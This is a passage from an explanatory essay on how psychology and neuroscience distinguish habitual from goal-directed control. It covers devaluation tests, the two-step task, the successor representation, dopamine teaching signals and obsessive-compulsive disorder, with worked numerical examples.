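Search has to get its answer from a tree that quickly becomes too large to explore, so its answer isn't always the more reliable one. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates how reliable each controller's answer is and uses the more reliable one. Each controller produces a range of plausible values for an action. The variance of that range measures the controller's uncertainty, and the controller with the smaller variance supplies the value. Uncertainty here means not knowing the action's value. An animal that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time can't predict the result of the next press, but it isn't uncertain about the lever's value.

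Early in training, search works better than cached values because it makes fuller use of each experience. Suppose an untrained rat's stored values are all 0, again with a learning rate of 0.1. The first pellet raises the value of magazine entry to 0.1 and leaves the lever press at 0. After the second pellet, the value of the lever press is still only 0.01. A rat with a world model could link the press to the food after the first pellet. The brain should therefore rely on search at first.

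Both controllers become more certain with training, but never completely certain, because the model assumes that the world may change and that old experience gradually loses its relevance. An animal has to skip branches or approximate when it searches, so the model adds a little error at every step of the search, but none for reading out a stored value. Finding the value of the lever press takes one more step of search than finding the value of magazine entry. In the simulations, that extra step was enough to make the cache the more certain controller of the lever press late in training, while search kept control of magazine entry.

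The model also reproduces the finding that rats trained with two levers for two foods stay goal-directed. Their experience is spread over more situations and actions, so they have less recent information about each. This resembles early training, when search does better.

Daw and colleagues propose that both controllers aim at the same rewards and that the brain uses the cache when it expects the cache to be more accurate. They contrast this model with theories in economics in which impulses interfere with rational choice. The system can fail when an experimenter devalues a food pellet, because the cache has no fresh information about the pellet's value.

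The account of overtraining depends heavily on the error that the model adds to each step of search. Search makes better use of experience at every stage, so without that error its estimates would presumably remain the more certain ones and practice would never produce a habit. The evidence about actions near the reward is also weak. In the experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan rely on for magazine entry, the effect was statistically significant only when the results of several groups of rats were combined, and they acknowledge that few other such experiments had been published. Visits to the magazine may also be conditioned reactions to food. Finally, the model divides the task into single choices and has no rate of pressing, so unlike the correlation in Perez and Dickinson's model, it doesn't explain why interval schedules produce habits when ratio schedules don't.

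The two models also differ about what happens to goal-directed control during long training. In Perez and Dickinson's model, its strength $g$ fades as the rat's pace becomes steady. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's, the world model remains intact but the brain stops using it. According to Daw and colleagues, damage to the infralimbic area restores goal-directed control in rats that had already become habitual. A rat could hardly recover its sensitivity to devaluation if it no longer knew what the lever produced, so this favours the idea that habits override that knowledge. It also makes the infralimbic area a candidate for where the brain chooses between the two kinds of control.

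There is a difference over the leftover presses after devaluation, too. Perez and Dickinson add the strengths of habit and goal-directed control, so the remaining presses come from habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan let one controller supply the value and then make the choice partly random, with the probability of each action proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the animal choose the best action more consistently. With $\beta$ set to 3 for illustration, a rat facing a press worth 1 and a magazine entry worth 0 presses about 95% of the time. If search then reduces the press to 0, both actions are worth the same and the rat presses half the time. Some pressing therefore survives even under pure goal-directed control, and a rat that slows down without stopping is not necessarily part habit.

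In the experiment with two actions in sequence, rats that had been made sick after consuming sugar reduced the earlier action only if they had tasted the sugar again. The usual explanation is incentive learning, in which an animal learns an outcome's present value by experiencing it in the relevant bodily state, such as being full or having an aversion. Until the rat tastes the sugar again, its goal-directed system still uses the old value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the search controller already has the new value, and that another taste makes this value more certain, so that the search controller can take over from the cache. Rats without a working cache would provide a sharper test of the model, because they should not need the second taste if Daw and colleagues are right, but should still need it if the usual explanation is right.

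### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig put forward a different theory in 2019. In it a habit contains no value of any kind, and an animal strengthens it just by repeating the action. They worked this out in a computer simulation and did no new animal experiments, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports. A simple form of the rule is

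$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha \, [\, A - H(s,a) \,]$$

where $H$ is the strength of the habit and $A$ is 1 if the animal performed that action in that situation and 0 if it did something else. This has the same shape as the temporal-difference update, but reward doesn't appear in it.

The two rules give different results when a trained rat earns a devalued pellet. Suppose the habit of pressing has a strength of 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The rat presses and gets a pellet it finds disgusting. The habit's strength still rises to 0.91 because the rat has pressed once more, whereas a cached value would fall over repeated trials. The habit can weaken only if something else makes the rat stop pressing.

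Useful habits come from the goal-directed system. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the habit system learns from every action the animal takes, including those the goal-directed system chose. If an animal keeps choosing the same action because it is rewarded, it gradually forms a habit of doing it. In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the rewards swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better. The habit of choosing A persists, and a habit of choosing B starts to dominate only much later, once the simulated animal has been choosing B consistently. Behaviour comes from a weighted mixture of the two systems, and the weight on goal-directed control falls as the habits strengthen and recovers after the swap.

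The theory accounts for the effects of overtraining and for insensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation, so the standard tests don't distinguish it from the caching theory. Miller and colleagues give two reasons to prefer it. One is that psychologists have often described habits as the product of repetition, whether or not the repeated action was rewarded. The other comes from studies of brain activity, some of which use a choice game called the two-step task. Damage to different brain regions separates habits cleanly from goal-directed actions, but the signals that researchers attribute to model-free and model-based learning appear largely in the same regions, mostly in the goal-directed circuit.

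If this is right, model-free and model-based control are both goal-directed, since both depend on expected reward, and habit is something else. Dolan and Dayan would then have been wrong to adopt the pairing of habit with model-free learning, and a comparison between animal habits and an AI agent trained to store values would rest on a mistaken premise.

Studies of people provide some support for the role of repetition in forming habits. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants made a response separately from how much it was worth. The more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit was at test, and this kind of habit was largely unrelated to measures of habit that depend on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) likewise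 describes a bias toward repeated actions that doesn't directly depend on past rewards. But in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022), extra repetition did not increase habitual responding, even though participants said their responses had become more automatic. One explanation offered there is that a measurable change would take weeks or months of practice, which may be true but makes the theory difficult to refute in a laboratory.

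### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

A brain that strengthened actions merely because the animal performed them would need a signal for doing so. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report finding one in mice. This signal, the action prediction error, is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action, regardless of whether the action earns a reward. It is the term in brackets in the repetition rule. If a mouse turns left at a sound that has led it to turn left half the time, the error is 0.5. Once it turns left 95% of the time, the error for a left turn is 0.05.

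The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of overlapping tones, and went to a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other if they were mostly high. Correct choices earned a reward. The experimenters measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, at the bottom, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when an expected reward did not arrive, as expected of a reward prediction error signal. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and it barely responded to reward.

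A signal that only accompanied movement would look similar at first, so the experimenters tested whether this one depended on how predictable the movement was. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed or turning did not explain the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice for the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the same movement grew again. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not change it significantly.

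The experimenters then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail at the moment of choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice paired with stimulation. The stimulation did not push them to one side on the trial itself, and they neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it. Stimulation at the time of the reward had no effect on later choices. These results are consistent with dopamine strengthening the link between a sound and an action without making anything seem more valuable.

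Greenstreet and colleagues also simulated how the two signals might work together. A simulated animal with only the value-free system never learned the task, because it kept repeating the random choices it started with. It learned with only the value-based system, and learned faster with both. This fits the results from real mice, in which silencing neurons in the tail made no significant difference early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

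The simulation also offers an alternative to arbitration. In the model of Daw, Niv and Dayan, something in the brain has to compare two uncertainties. Greenstreet and colleagues instead let the action preferences in the value-based system fade when rewards stopped being surprising. Control then passed to the value-free system without anything comparing the two systems. A separate part of the value-based system kept the expected value of each situation, so the simulated animal still had this information when its actions no longer depended on it.

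Other experiments weaken the link between dopamine and cached values from the opposite direction. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), experimenters set off bursts of dopamine activity while rats were learning which events followed which signals. The rats learned to connect the signals with the specific events that followed, which is the sort of knowledge a world model needs. The signals did not become valuable in themselves, though they should have if dopamine wrote values into a cache. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum also tracked errors in predicting signals that had no value. These results suggest that dopamine has a role in search, a question that Daw, Niv and Dayan had called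 wholly unresolved in 2005.

They don't show that habits are free of values, and the mouse study doesn't settle the question either. Its evidence comes from recording, stimulating and silencing neurons, not from a devaluation test of the mice's choices. It also looked at the tail of the striatum, while the lesion studies of habit looked at the dorsolateral part. Greenstreet and colleagues suspect that dopamine linked to movement plays the same role there, but they recorded responses to reward in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reproduces dopamine signals from the dorsolateral striatum using an error that compares the reward an animal receives with the reward it expected from the stimulus. So at least part of the dopamine signal appears to depend on reward in the region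 that rats need for their habits.

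## What can these tests fail to show?

Researchers can misread a devaluation test in either direction. They usually conclude that a rat was pressing toward a goal if it stops pressing for a devalued food, and from habit if it carries on. But an animal can respond to a food's new value without planning, and an animal that plans can keep working for a food it refuses to eat.

### Predictions stored in advance

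Cached values and tree search aren't the only ways to choose an action. An agent can also use a successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each later situation and keeps the rewards in a separate list. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the number stored for a situation $s$ and a later situation $\tilde{s}$ as

$$M(s,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{I}[s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

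The term $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 when it isn't, so the sum counts visits. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant visits count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible futures. To value a situation, the agent multiplies each expected count by the reward in that place and adds up the results:

$$V(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s,\tilde{s}) \, R(\tilde{s})$$

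Suppose option A leads to C and then to E, which is worth 10, while option B leads to D and then to F, which is worth 1. Without discounting, the agent has stored one expected visit to E from A and one to F from B. It therefore values A at 10 and B at 1, and chooses A.

Now E becomes worthless, and the agent finds this out without starting from A again. It changes one entry in its list of rewards. The next time it values A, it gets $1 \times 0 = 0$ and switches to B at once.

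Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same but C now leads to F and D leads to E. The agent learns this by starting a few times from C and from D. It corrects its predictions for those two places, but its prediction for A changes only when it starts from A. It still expects A to end at E, so it values A at 10, chooses it, and gets 1. A planner with a world model stores each step separately, so it combines "A leads to C" with "C leads to F" and chooses B.

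The table gives the values of A and B after each change, before the agent has started from either of them again.

| Change | Cached values | Successor representation | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E becomes worthless | A = 10, B = 1: chooses A, wrongly | A = 0, B = 1: chooses B | A = 0, B = 1: chooses B |
| C and D swap destinations | A = 10, B = 1: chooses A, wrongly | A = 10, B = 1: chooses A, wrongly | A = 1, B = 10: chooses B |

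More trips from A don't necessarily correct this. With these numbers, the stored value of A falls toward 1 but never drops below the stored value of B, so an agent that never experiments would keep choosing A indefinitely.

A devaluation test changes only how much the animal wants the outcome. A rat that had stored the prediction "pressing leads to pellets" would pass without searching through any steps. It might also meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, since it predicts what pressing brings and acts on what it now wants. Devaluation can therefore show that an outcome matters to an animal's choice, but not that the animal planned.

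The stored predictions also assume that the agent will keep behaving as it has in the past. Suppose a side path had always led from C to a place worth 5, but the agent never took it because E was better. When E becomes worthless, A is worth 5. But the agent has no stored visits to the side path, so it values A at 0 and chooses B, which is worth 1.

### Do people store predictions this way?

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test that separates the two kinds of change. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see each sequence again, but starting from the second image. In one condition, the two rewards are swapped. In the other, the third images are swapped, and each is still followed by its original reward. Finally, participants say which starting image they prefer. Either change should reverse their preference,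 although they have never seen a starting image lead to its new result.

In 2017, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues reported two studies in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. People adjusted to changed rewards but were less sensitive to changed sequences. An agent using cached values would fail to adjust to either change, while one using a full world model would adjust to both. The researchers concluded that people partly rely on a successor representation, which they described as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

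Another explanation is that people do plan but are slower to learn about new routes than about new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of such a planner and of agents that use a successor representation. The side-path problem could distinguish them because only a reward changes. A planner that is slow to learn routes should still find the better path, while an agent whose predictions are based on its old choices should miss it.

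Miller and colleagues objected that signals for model-free and model-based learning appear largely in the same brain regions. The successor representation may also help explain this overlap. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows how the temporal-difference update, the standard rule for learning cached values, can produce some of the flexibility of planning when it is applied to a successor representation. One learning mechanism could then produce both kinds of signal.

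### The two-step task

A devaluation test changes an outcome's value once, but researchers who want to relate choices to brain activity prefer a long series of choices in which values keep changing. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task for this purpose in 2011.

On each trial, a person chooses left or right. Left usually leads to place X and right to place Y, but on a random 30% of trials, a rare transition takes the person to the other place. The person then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain that the chances of reward for the four possible second choices drift between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

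The informative trials are those on which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose someone chooses left, lands unexpectedly in Y and wins. Under model-free control, the win raises the stored value of going left, so the person is more likely to go left again. A planner instead raises its estimate of Y. If both places had a value of 0.5 and the win lifts Y to 0.6, the options are now worth

$$\text{left} = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$$

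$$\text{right} = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

The planner therefore switches to right, although it has just won by going left.

Researchers look at how often people repeat their first choice. They infer model-free control if a reward makes repetition more likely after either transition, and planning if it makes repetition more likely after a common transition but less likely after a rare one. People usually show a mixture of both patterns. Researchers still use the task to measure planning. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (2025), for example, draws on five samples of people who completed versions of it.

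Planning brings almost no benefit in the original task. When Akam and colleagues simulated it, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Animals tend to abandon demanding strategies that gain them so little, and may choose the same option every time. Versions for animals therefore need a bigger difference between good and bad choices.

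Akam and colleagues examined one such version. Each choice leads to its usual place 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One place gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap from time to time. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

### Habits that look like plans

In the sharper version of the test, a simple model-free agent that ignores transitions produced the pattern that researchers take as evidence of planning.

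This happens because of what the agent preferred before the trial. Suppose X is currently the good place, so left is the better choice. If a reward follows a common transition, the agent usually went left and reached X, but if it follows a rare transition, the agent usually went right and reached X by luck. If the agent chose each side equally often, the better choice would account for four in five of the rewarded trials with a common transition, but only one in five of those with a rare transition. When the agent makes the better choice, it tends to have preferred that choice more strongly beforehand, so it is more likely to repeat it. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one.

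The correction doesn't help with more elaborate habits. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that treats the result of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. It learns, by ordinary model-free learning, something like these four rules:

- After a reward in X, go left.
- After a reward in Y, go right.
- After no reward in X, go right.
- After no reward in Y, go left.

After going left, landing in Y and winning, this agent goes right, as the planner does. But it doesn't predict where right leads. It has only learned that after a win in Y, going right tends to be rewarded. Its behavior looked like planning even after the correction.

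Another simulated agent used its recent rewards to infer which place was currently the good one, and had a fixed response for each place. Its choices closely resembled a planner's. Both agents won more often than the simple model-free agent, so an animal with a lot of practice would have a reason to learn such strategies.

This is a bigger problem for animal studies than for most human ones. Experimenters usually tell people how the task works, and Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence that people plan when they know this. A rat has to discover the task's structure over many sessions, which gives it plenty of time to learn the four rules. But people might also start using such rules after long practice.

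*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the task designed to rule these habits out. The transitions occasionally reverse, so that left usually leads to Y and right to X. An agent that still goes right after winning in Y will now usually end up in X. A planner only has to update its world model. To find out whether an agent plans, experimenters have to change where its actions lead as well as what the results are worth. The same principle applies to the images in the human test and to the swap of C and D.

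### Plans that look like habits

The two-step task can also make a planner look habitual. Since the original task has two choices per trial, a person might choose a sequence in advance, such as "left, then the upper button". If the person is rewarded for that sequence after a rare transition, they may choose it again. The standard analysis counts the repeated left choice as model-free, although the person may have selected the sequence because of where it led.

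Dezfouli and Balleine's experiments, which *Hierarchical Action Control* reviews, suggest that people do this. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when the first choice had led somewhere different this time. They responded in under 379 milliseconds when they completed such a sequence, but took more than 437 milliseconds when they departed from it. Models that combined single-step planning with cached values reproduced people's first choices as well as a model with sequences did, but only the model with sequences also reproduced their second choices.

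The mixture of planning and habit that researchers find in people's first choices may come from a planner that sometimes selects single actions and sometimes ready-made sequences. Within a sequence, the second action does not depend on where the first one led, but the person may have chosen the whole sequence for its outcome.

### Five attempts to create habits in people

If practice turns actions into habits, researchers should be able to create a habit in a laboratory by making people practise. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), only one published experiment had done so. In that 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys for snacks, and those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, including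 two close replications of the 2009 study.

The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor against an effect of training on sensitivity to devaluation. A value of 4 means that the data were four times as likely if training had no such effect as if it had one.

| Task | People | Training compared | Evidence against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
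| Pressing pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Inconclusive, slightly favouring an effect |
| Pressing keys for points, with a test under time pressure | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | 3.7 |

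In the shock experiment, the experimenters devalued one shock by disconnecting its electrode. People then responded 74% less to the signal for that shock, but only 2% less to the signal for the other one. The noise experiment came closest to showing a habit. The group with 48 trials per signal adjusted less well than the group with 4, but the group with 96 did not differ from the group with 4, which is hard to explain if practice was responsible for the poorer adjustment.

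The two snack experiments are the most informative because they repeated, with larger groups, the procedure that had worked before. People in both experiments pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, and three days of training did not change this. In Amsterdam, the experimenters added a fast test in which people were supposed to press only for the snack they still wanted. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other.

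De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that practice never creates habits in people. One diary study found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254, so three days of practice may be far too few. Both replications reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they no longer wanted the food, whereas the original study gave this instruction only on the first day. The original participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to weaken their goal-directed control. Healthy people may also form habits but easily override them when they know they are being tested.

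Later results are mixed: repetition strengthened habits in Nebe and colleagues' experiments, but not in the 2022 study with a symmetrical revaluation task.

If several times as much practice doesn't change a person's score on a devaluation test, as in the five failures, the score is probably not a good measure of habit strength. De Wit and colleagues think these tests mainly measure goal-directed control, so a person who keeps responding for a devalued outcome may simply be bad at using what they know about it. This matters for research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, which has often treated such results as evidence of unusually strong habits.

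Comparisons with the two-step task support the same conclusion. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who planned more in that task also adjusted better to devaluation, but their model-free scores, the task's measure of habit, were unrelated to how well they adjusted. The two tests seem to measure the same kind of planning but not the same kind of habit.

### A planner that keeps pressing

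An animal may also ignore a devaluation because it has learned that the food is bad but thinks this is true only in certain circumstances. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, built a simulated rat that works this way. It chooses every action by planning and has no cached values or habits.

The simulated rat sorts its experiences into contexts and learns a separate world model for each. It has to infer which context it is in from cues such as the surroundings, the presence of a lever, and the results of its actions. Garrett and colleagues call these contexts latent, meaning hidden. If the rat assigns getting sick from pellets to a different context from pressing the lever, its world model for the lever context doesn't change. When the lever returns, the rat predicts that pressing will bring a pellet and that the pellet will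 be good, so it presses.

This explains why long training might make a planner look habitual. In the simulations, the rat had either 30 or 60 lever trials before the experimenters paired the pellets with sickness. After 30 trials, it mostly treated the sickness as new information about the context it already knew, and pressed less. After 60 trials, it was more likely to assign the sickness to a separate context, and pressed about as much as a control rat whose pellets had not been paired with sickness.

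The difference comes from how surprising the bad pellets are. Suppose a rat keeps a tally of good and bad pellets, starting with one imaginary pellet of each kind. After 30 good pellets, it gives the next one a 1 in 32 chance of being bad. After 60, the chance is 1 in 62. After longer training, a run of bad pellets is therefore much harder to reconcile with the old context, and a new context becomes the better explanation.

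The simulated rat refused the pellets in a consumption test without the lever, because that situation was more like the one in which it had been sick. Refusing the food but continuing to press for it has long been the standard sign of a habit, yet this simulated rat did both by planning alone.

Real rats have shown something similar. Garrett and colleagues cite an experiment from Bouton's laboratory in which rats learned an aversion to the food either in the chamber where they had pressed the lever or in different surroundings. Only the rats that learned it in the same chamber pressed less afterwards, though both groups ate less of the food when it was offered in that chamber. Bouton also reviews evidence that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control in animals that had formed a habit. An animal that fails a devaluation test may therefore still have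 the knowledge needed to pass it.

The latent-context account doesn't explain every habit, and Garrett and colleagues think it likely that the brain also uses simpler methods. The account fits less well when experimenters devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test, because the animal is still full when the lever returns. It also has trouble explaining why an animal would keep pressing after contingency degradation, in which pressing stops making food more likely. A planner might infer a new context, but it would have no reason to expect pressing to bring more food there, so it should slow down. An animal that keeps pressing after both devaluation and contingency degradation is therefore a better candidate for habit than one that has only failed the devaluation test.

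### When two groups do not differ

These tests also have a statistical problem. Reports of a habit are usually based on finding no difference between rats whose food was devalued and rats whose food was not. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that this treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none.

Small experiments can easily miss a real effect of devaluation. Suppose devaluation reduces pressing from 10 to 8 presses a minute, and individual rats typically differ from their group's average by about 4 presses a minute. With eight rats in each group, a standard significance test would miss the reduction more than four times in five. Researchers could then report a habit even though the rats were somewhat goal-directed.

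Researchers also have to test whether the effect of devaluation differs between short and long training, as Hu and colleagues did for their fast and slow schedules. Finding a significant effect only after short training is not enough, because the two effects could be nearly the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. A Bayes factor also helps, because it can distinguish evidence that two groups are alike from a lack of evidence either way. The factor of 1.8 in De Wit and colleagues' shock experiment mostly indicates a lack of evidence, while their snack experiments give moderate support for no effect.

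Even if two groups really respond alike, habit is only one possible reason. An animal might be confused, might have forgotten which action brings which food, or might know this but fail to connect it with what it now wants. In each case the goal-directed system is still in control but working badly. A convincing case for habit needs positive evidence, such as responses that become faster with practice. The experiments in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum made rats sensitive to devaluation again are stronger evidence, since brain damage seems unlikely to cure confusion or forgetfulness.

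### Are there really two kinds of control?

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue that these difficulties come from trying to fit all learning into two categories. Each kind of control can look like the other, and some behavior comes from neither. For example, someone who repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing may only be remembering the last trial, but a two-category analysis has to count this as planning, habit, or a mix of the two.

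They also argue that both kinds of control are made up of several processes. To plan, an agent has to recognise its situation, know where actions lead, know what the results are worth, search through the possibilities and keep its goal in mind. If stress or a drug makes people look less model-based, it could be disrupting any of these. An agent that uses cached values also has to recognise its situation and judge how good a reward is, so the two kinds of control may share some processes.

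The parts can also combine in ways that fit neither category. A planner can search two or three steps ahead and then use a cached value in place of the rest of the search. An agent can also use a world model to work out which past action led to a reward and update that action's cached value, but never use it to look ahead.

This is a strong objection to treating "model-based" and "model-free" as names for two systems in the brain, but a weaker one to using them to describe what information an agent uses when it chooses. Collins and Cockburn themselves accept that such a high-level description may be enough for research that applies the science of learning to other fields, such as AI and education. Whether an agent considers an outcome's current value affects what it will do when that value changes, regardless of which parts of the agent are responsible.

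*Hierarchical Action Control* offers another reply, which keeps both kinds of control but drops the idea that they compete. On this view, a goal-directed process selects habits to reach a goal, as when someone decides to drive home and then makes the familiar turns without thinking about each one. The decision to drive home can be sensitive to its outcome even though the individual turns are not.

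Both replies require more careful labels than "a habitual rat" or "a planning agent". The agent that chose between A and B responded immediately when E lost its value, but not when C and D swapped destinations, so calling it goal-directed would accurately describe its response to the first change but be misleading about the second.

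## How does each kind of control go wrong in animals?

A habit goes wrong when an animal keeps performing an action that no longer serves its purpose. A driver who goes to their old house out of habit loses only a few minutes, but people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can be unable to stop doing things they describe as senseless. Goal-directed control can go wrong when an animal knows exactly what its action will bring, and acts on that knowledge, but values the result at what it used to be worth. This failure is closer to that of an AI agent that plans toward the wrong goal.

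### Compulsions as habits

People with OCD have recurring unwanted thoughts and perform acts, called compulsions, to neutralise them. *An Investigation of the Prerequisites to Goal-Directed Control* (Ironside, 2023) gives the example of someone who has vivid thoughts of hurting a relative without wanting to, and who keeps checking that the relative is unharmed. Compulsions look like habits because a cue sets them off and they continue whether or not they achieve anything.

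In 2011 Claire Gillan and colleagues tested this idea by comparing 21 patients with 30 healthy people on a version of outcome devaluation (*Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*). Participants saw a picture of a fruit and learned by trial and error which of two keys would win them another fruit, worth points. The experimenters then told them that two of the six fruits they could win no longer earned points. The pictures came up again in quick succession, and participants had to press for the fruits that still earned points and not for the other two, without seeing the results. Pressing for a worthless fruit was called a "slip of action".

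The patients made more slips than the healthy participants. According to *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, they also knew less about which action led to which outcome, although their knowledge of which key went with which picture was intact.

This could happen because patients form unusually strong habits that even a healthy goal-directed system would struggle to override, or because their goal-directed system is too weak to override ordinary habits. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that a devaluation test can't distinguish between these explanations, since a person would keep responding in either case.

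*Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* compared 25 patients with 25 healthy people. Both groups learned to avoid a shock to either wrist by responding with the foot on that side when a warning appeared. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode. De Wit and colleagues recount that patients did as well as healthy people after three training trials per warning, but after another 30 trials, patients responded more often than healthy people to the warning for the disconnected shock. Patients may have formed habits faster, or a weak goal-directed system may have coped well enough until practice had produced a habit that needed overriding.

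Later evidence points more toward weak goal-directed control. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* linked patients' excessive habits to overactivity in the caudate nucleus, the human counterpart of the region that rats need for goal-directed control. The investigators suggest that the problem is in goal-directed control rather than in the build-up of habits. A commentary, *Failure Modes of the Will*, says the overactivity could reasonably be interpreted as a sign of futile efforts to overcome a habit.

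An earlier study by Gillan, Otto and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They tested 90 people recruited online, who were not patients, by making one of two kinds of coin worthless while every choice still cost a cent. People who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to this devaluation, whatever their model-free scores. At least in this group, people differed in their response to devaluation because they differed in how much they planned.

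Ironside raises a more basic problem with the fruit task. Researchers usually score it by subtracting a person's response rate for worthless fruits from the rate for valuable ones. Suppose one person responds to 95% of both kinds and another to 50% of both. Both score zero, which researchers would read as habit. But the second person also misses half the valuable fruits and may never have learned the right keys, and a response can't become a habit if the person hasn't learned it. Ironside gave a modified task to 114 people with OCD symptoms and found that the disorder was more closely tied to failures in carrying out goal-directed action than to habitual insensitivity to value.

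A third view is that compulsions are goal-directed. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* describes the cognitive-behavioural theory of OCD, on which a compulsion serves a purpose such as preventing harm. Like the driver who copied down the wrong street number, the person who keeps checking on a relative would be acting sensibly on a false belief. On the habit theory, the frightening thought is a rationalisation that comes after the urge to check.

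The laboratory results fit poorly with the view that patients simply have a different goal. *Failure Modes of the Will* points out that patients and healthy people didn't differ in how well they understood the shock experiment. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports a gap between what patients knew about an action's effects and what they did. But people can be surer that an electrode is disconnected than that a relative is safe, so false beliefs could still play a larger part in everyday compulsions than in these experiments.

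### Pursuing an outcome at its old value

A rat that learns to press a lever for pellets while hungry may keep pressing as much once it is full, when it should press less. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, 1995) confirmed this earlier finding by Bernard Balleine. In a test without pellets, rats that were no longer hungry pressed about as much as hungry ones. They pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while well fed between training and the test.

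The same thing happens in reverse. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, describe an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a food that was new to them, then made them hungry. Hunger alone had no detectable effect on their pressing, but rats that had eaten the new food while hungry pressed more.

Balleine and Dickinson explain both results by incentive learning: until the rat has eaten the food in its new state, its decisions rest on the old value. We can write the value of a press as

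$$P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) \times w$$

where $w$ is what the rat takes a pellet to be worth. Suppose one press in ten pays and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat, so a press is worth 1. If a pellet is worth only 1 to a full rat, a press should now be worth 0.1. But the rat learned $w$ when it was hungry and has had no occasion to correct it, so it still values a press at 1.

(The satiety tests described earlier avoid this problem because the rat fills up on the same food that it has been working for. By the time of the test, it has tasted that food on a full stomach.)

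A rat can keep pressing at the old rate without having a habit, though it looks just like a rat that has one. If it has no habit, eating the pellets without pressing for them is enough to reduce its pressing in an extinction test, whereas a habit built from past rewards would not weaken.

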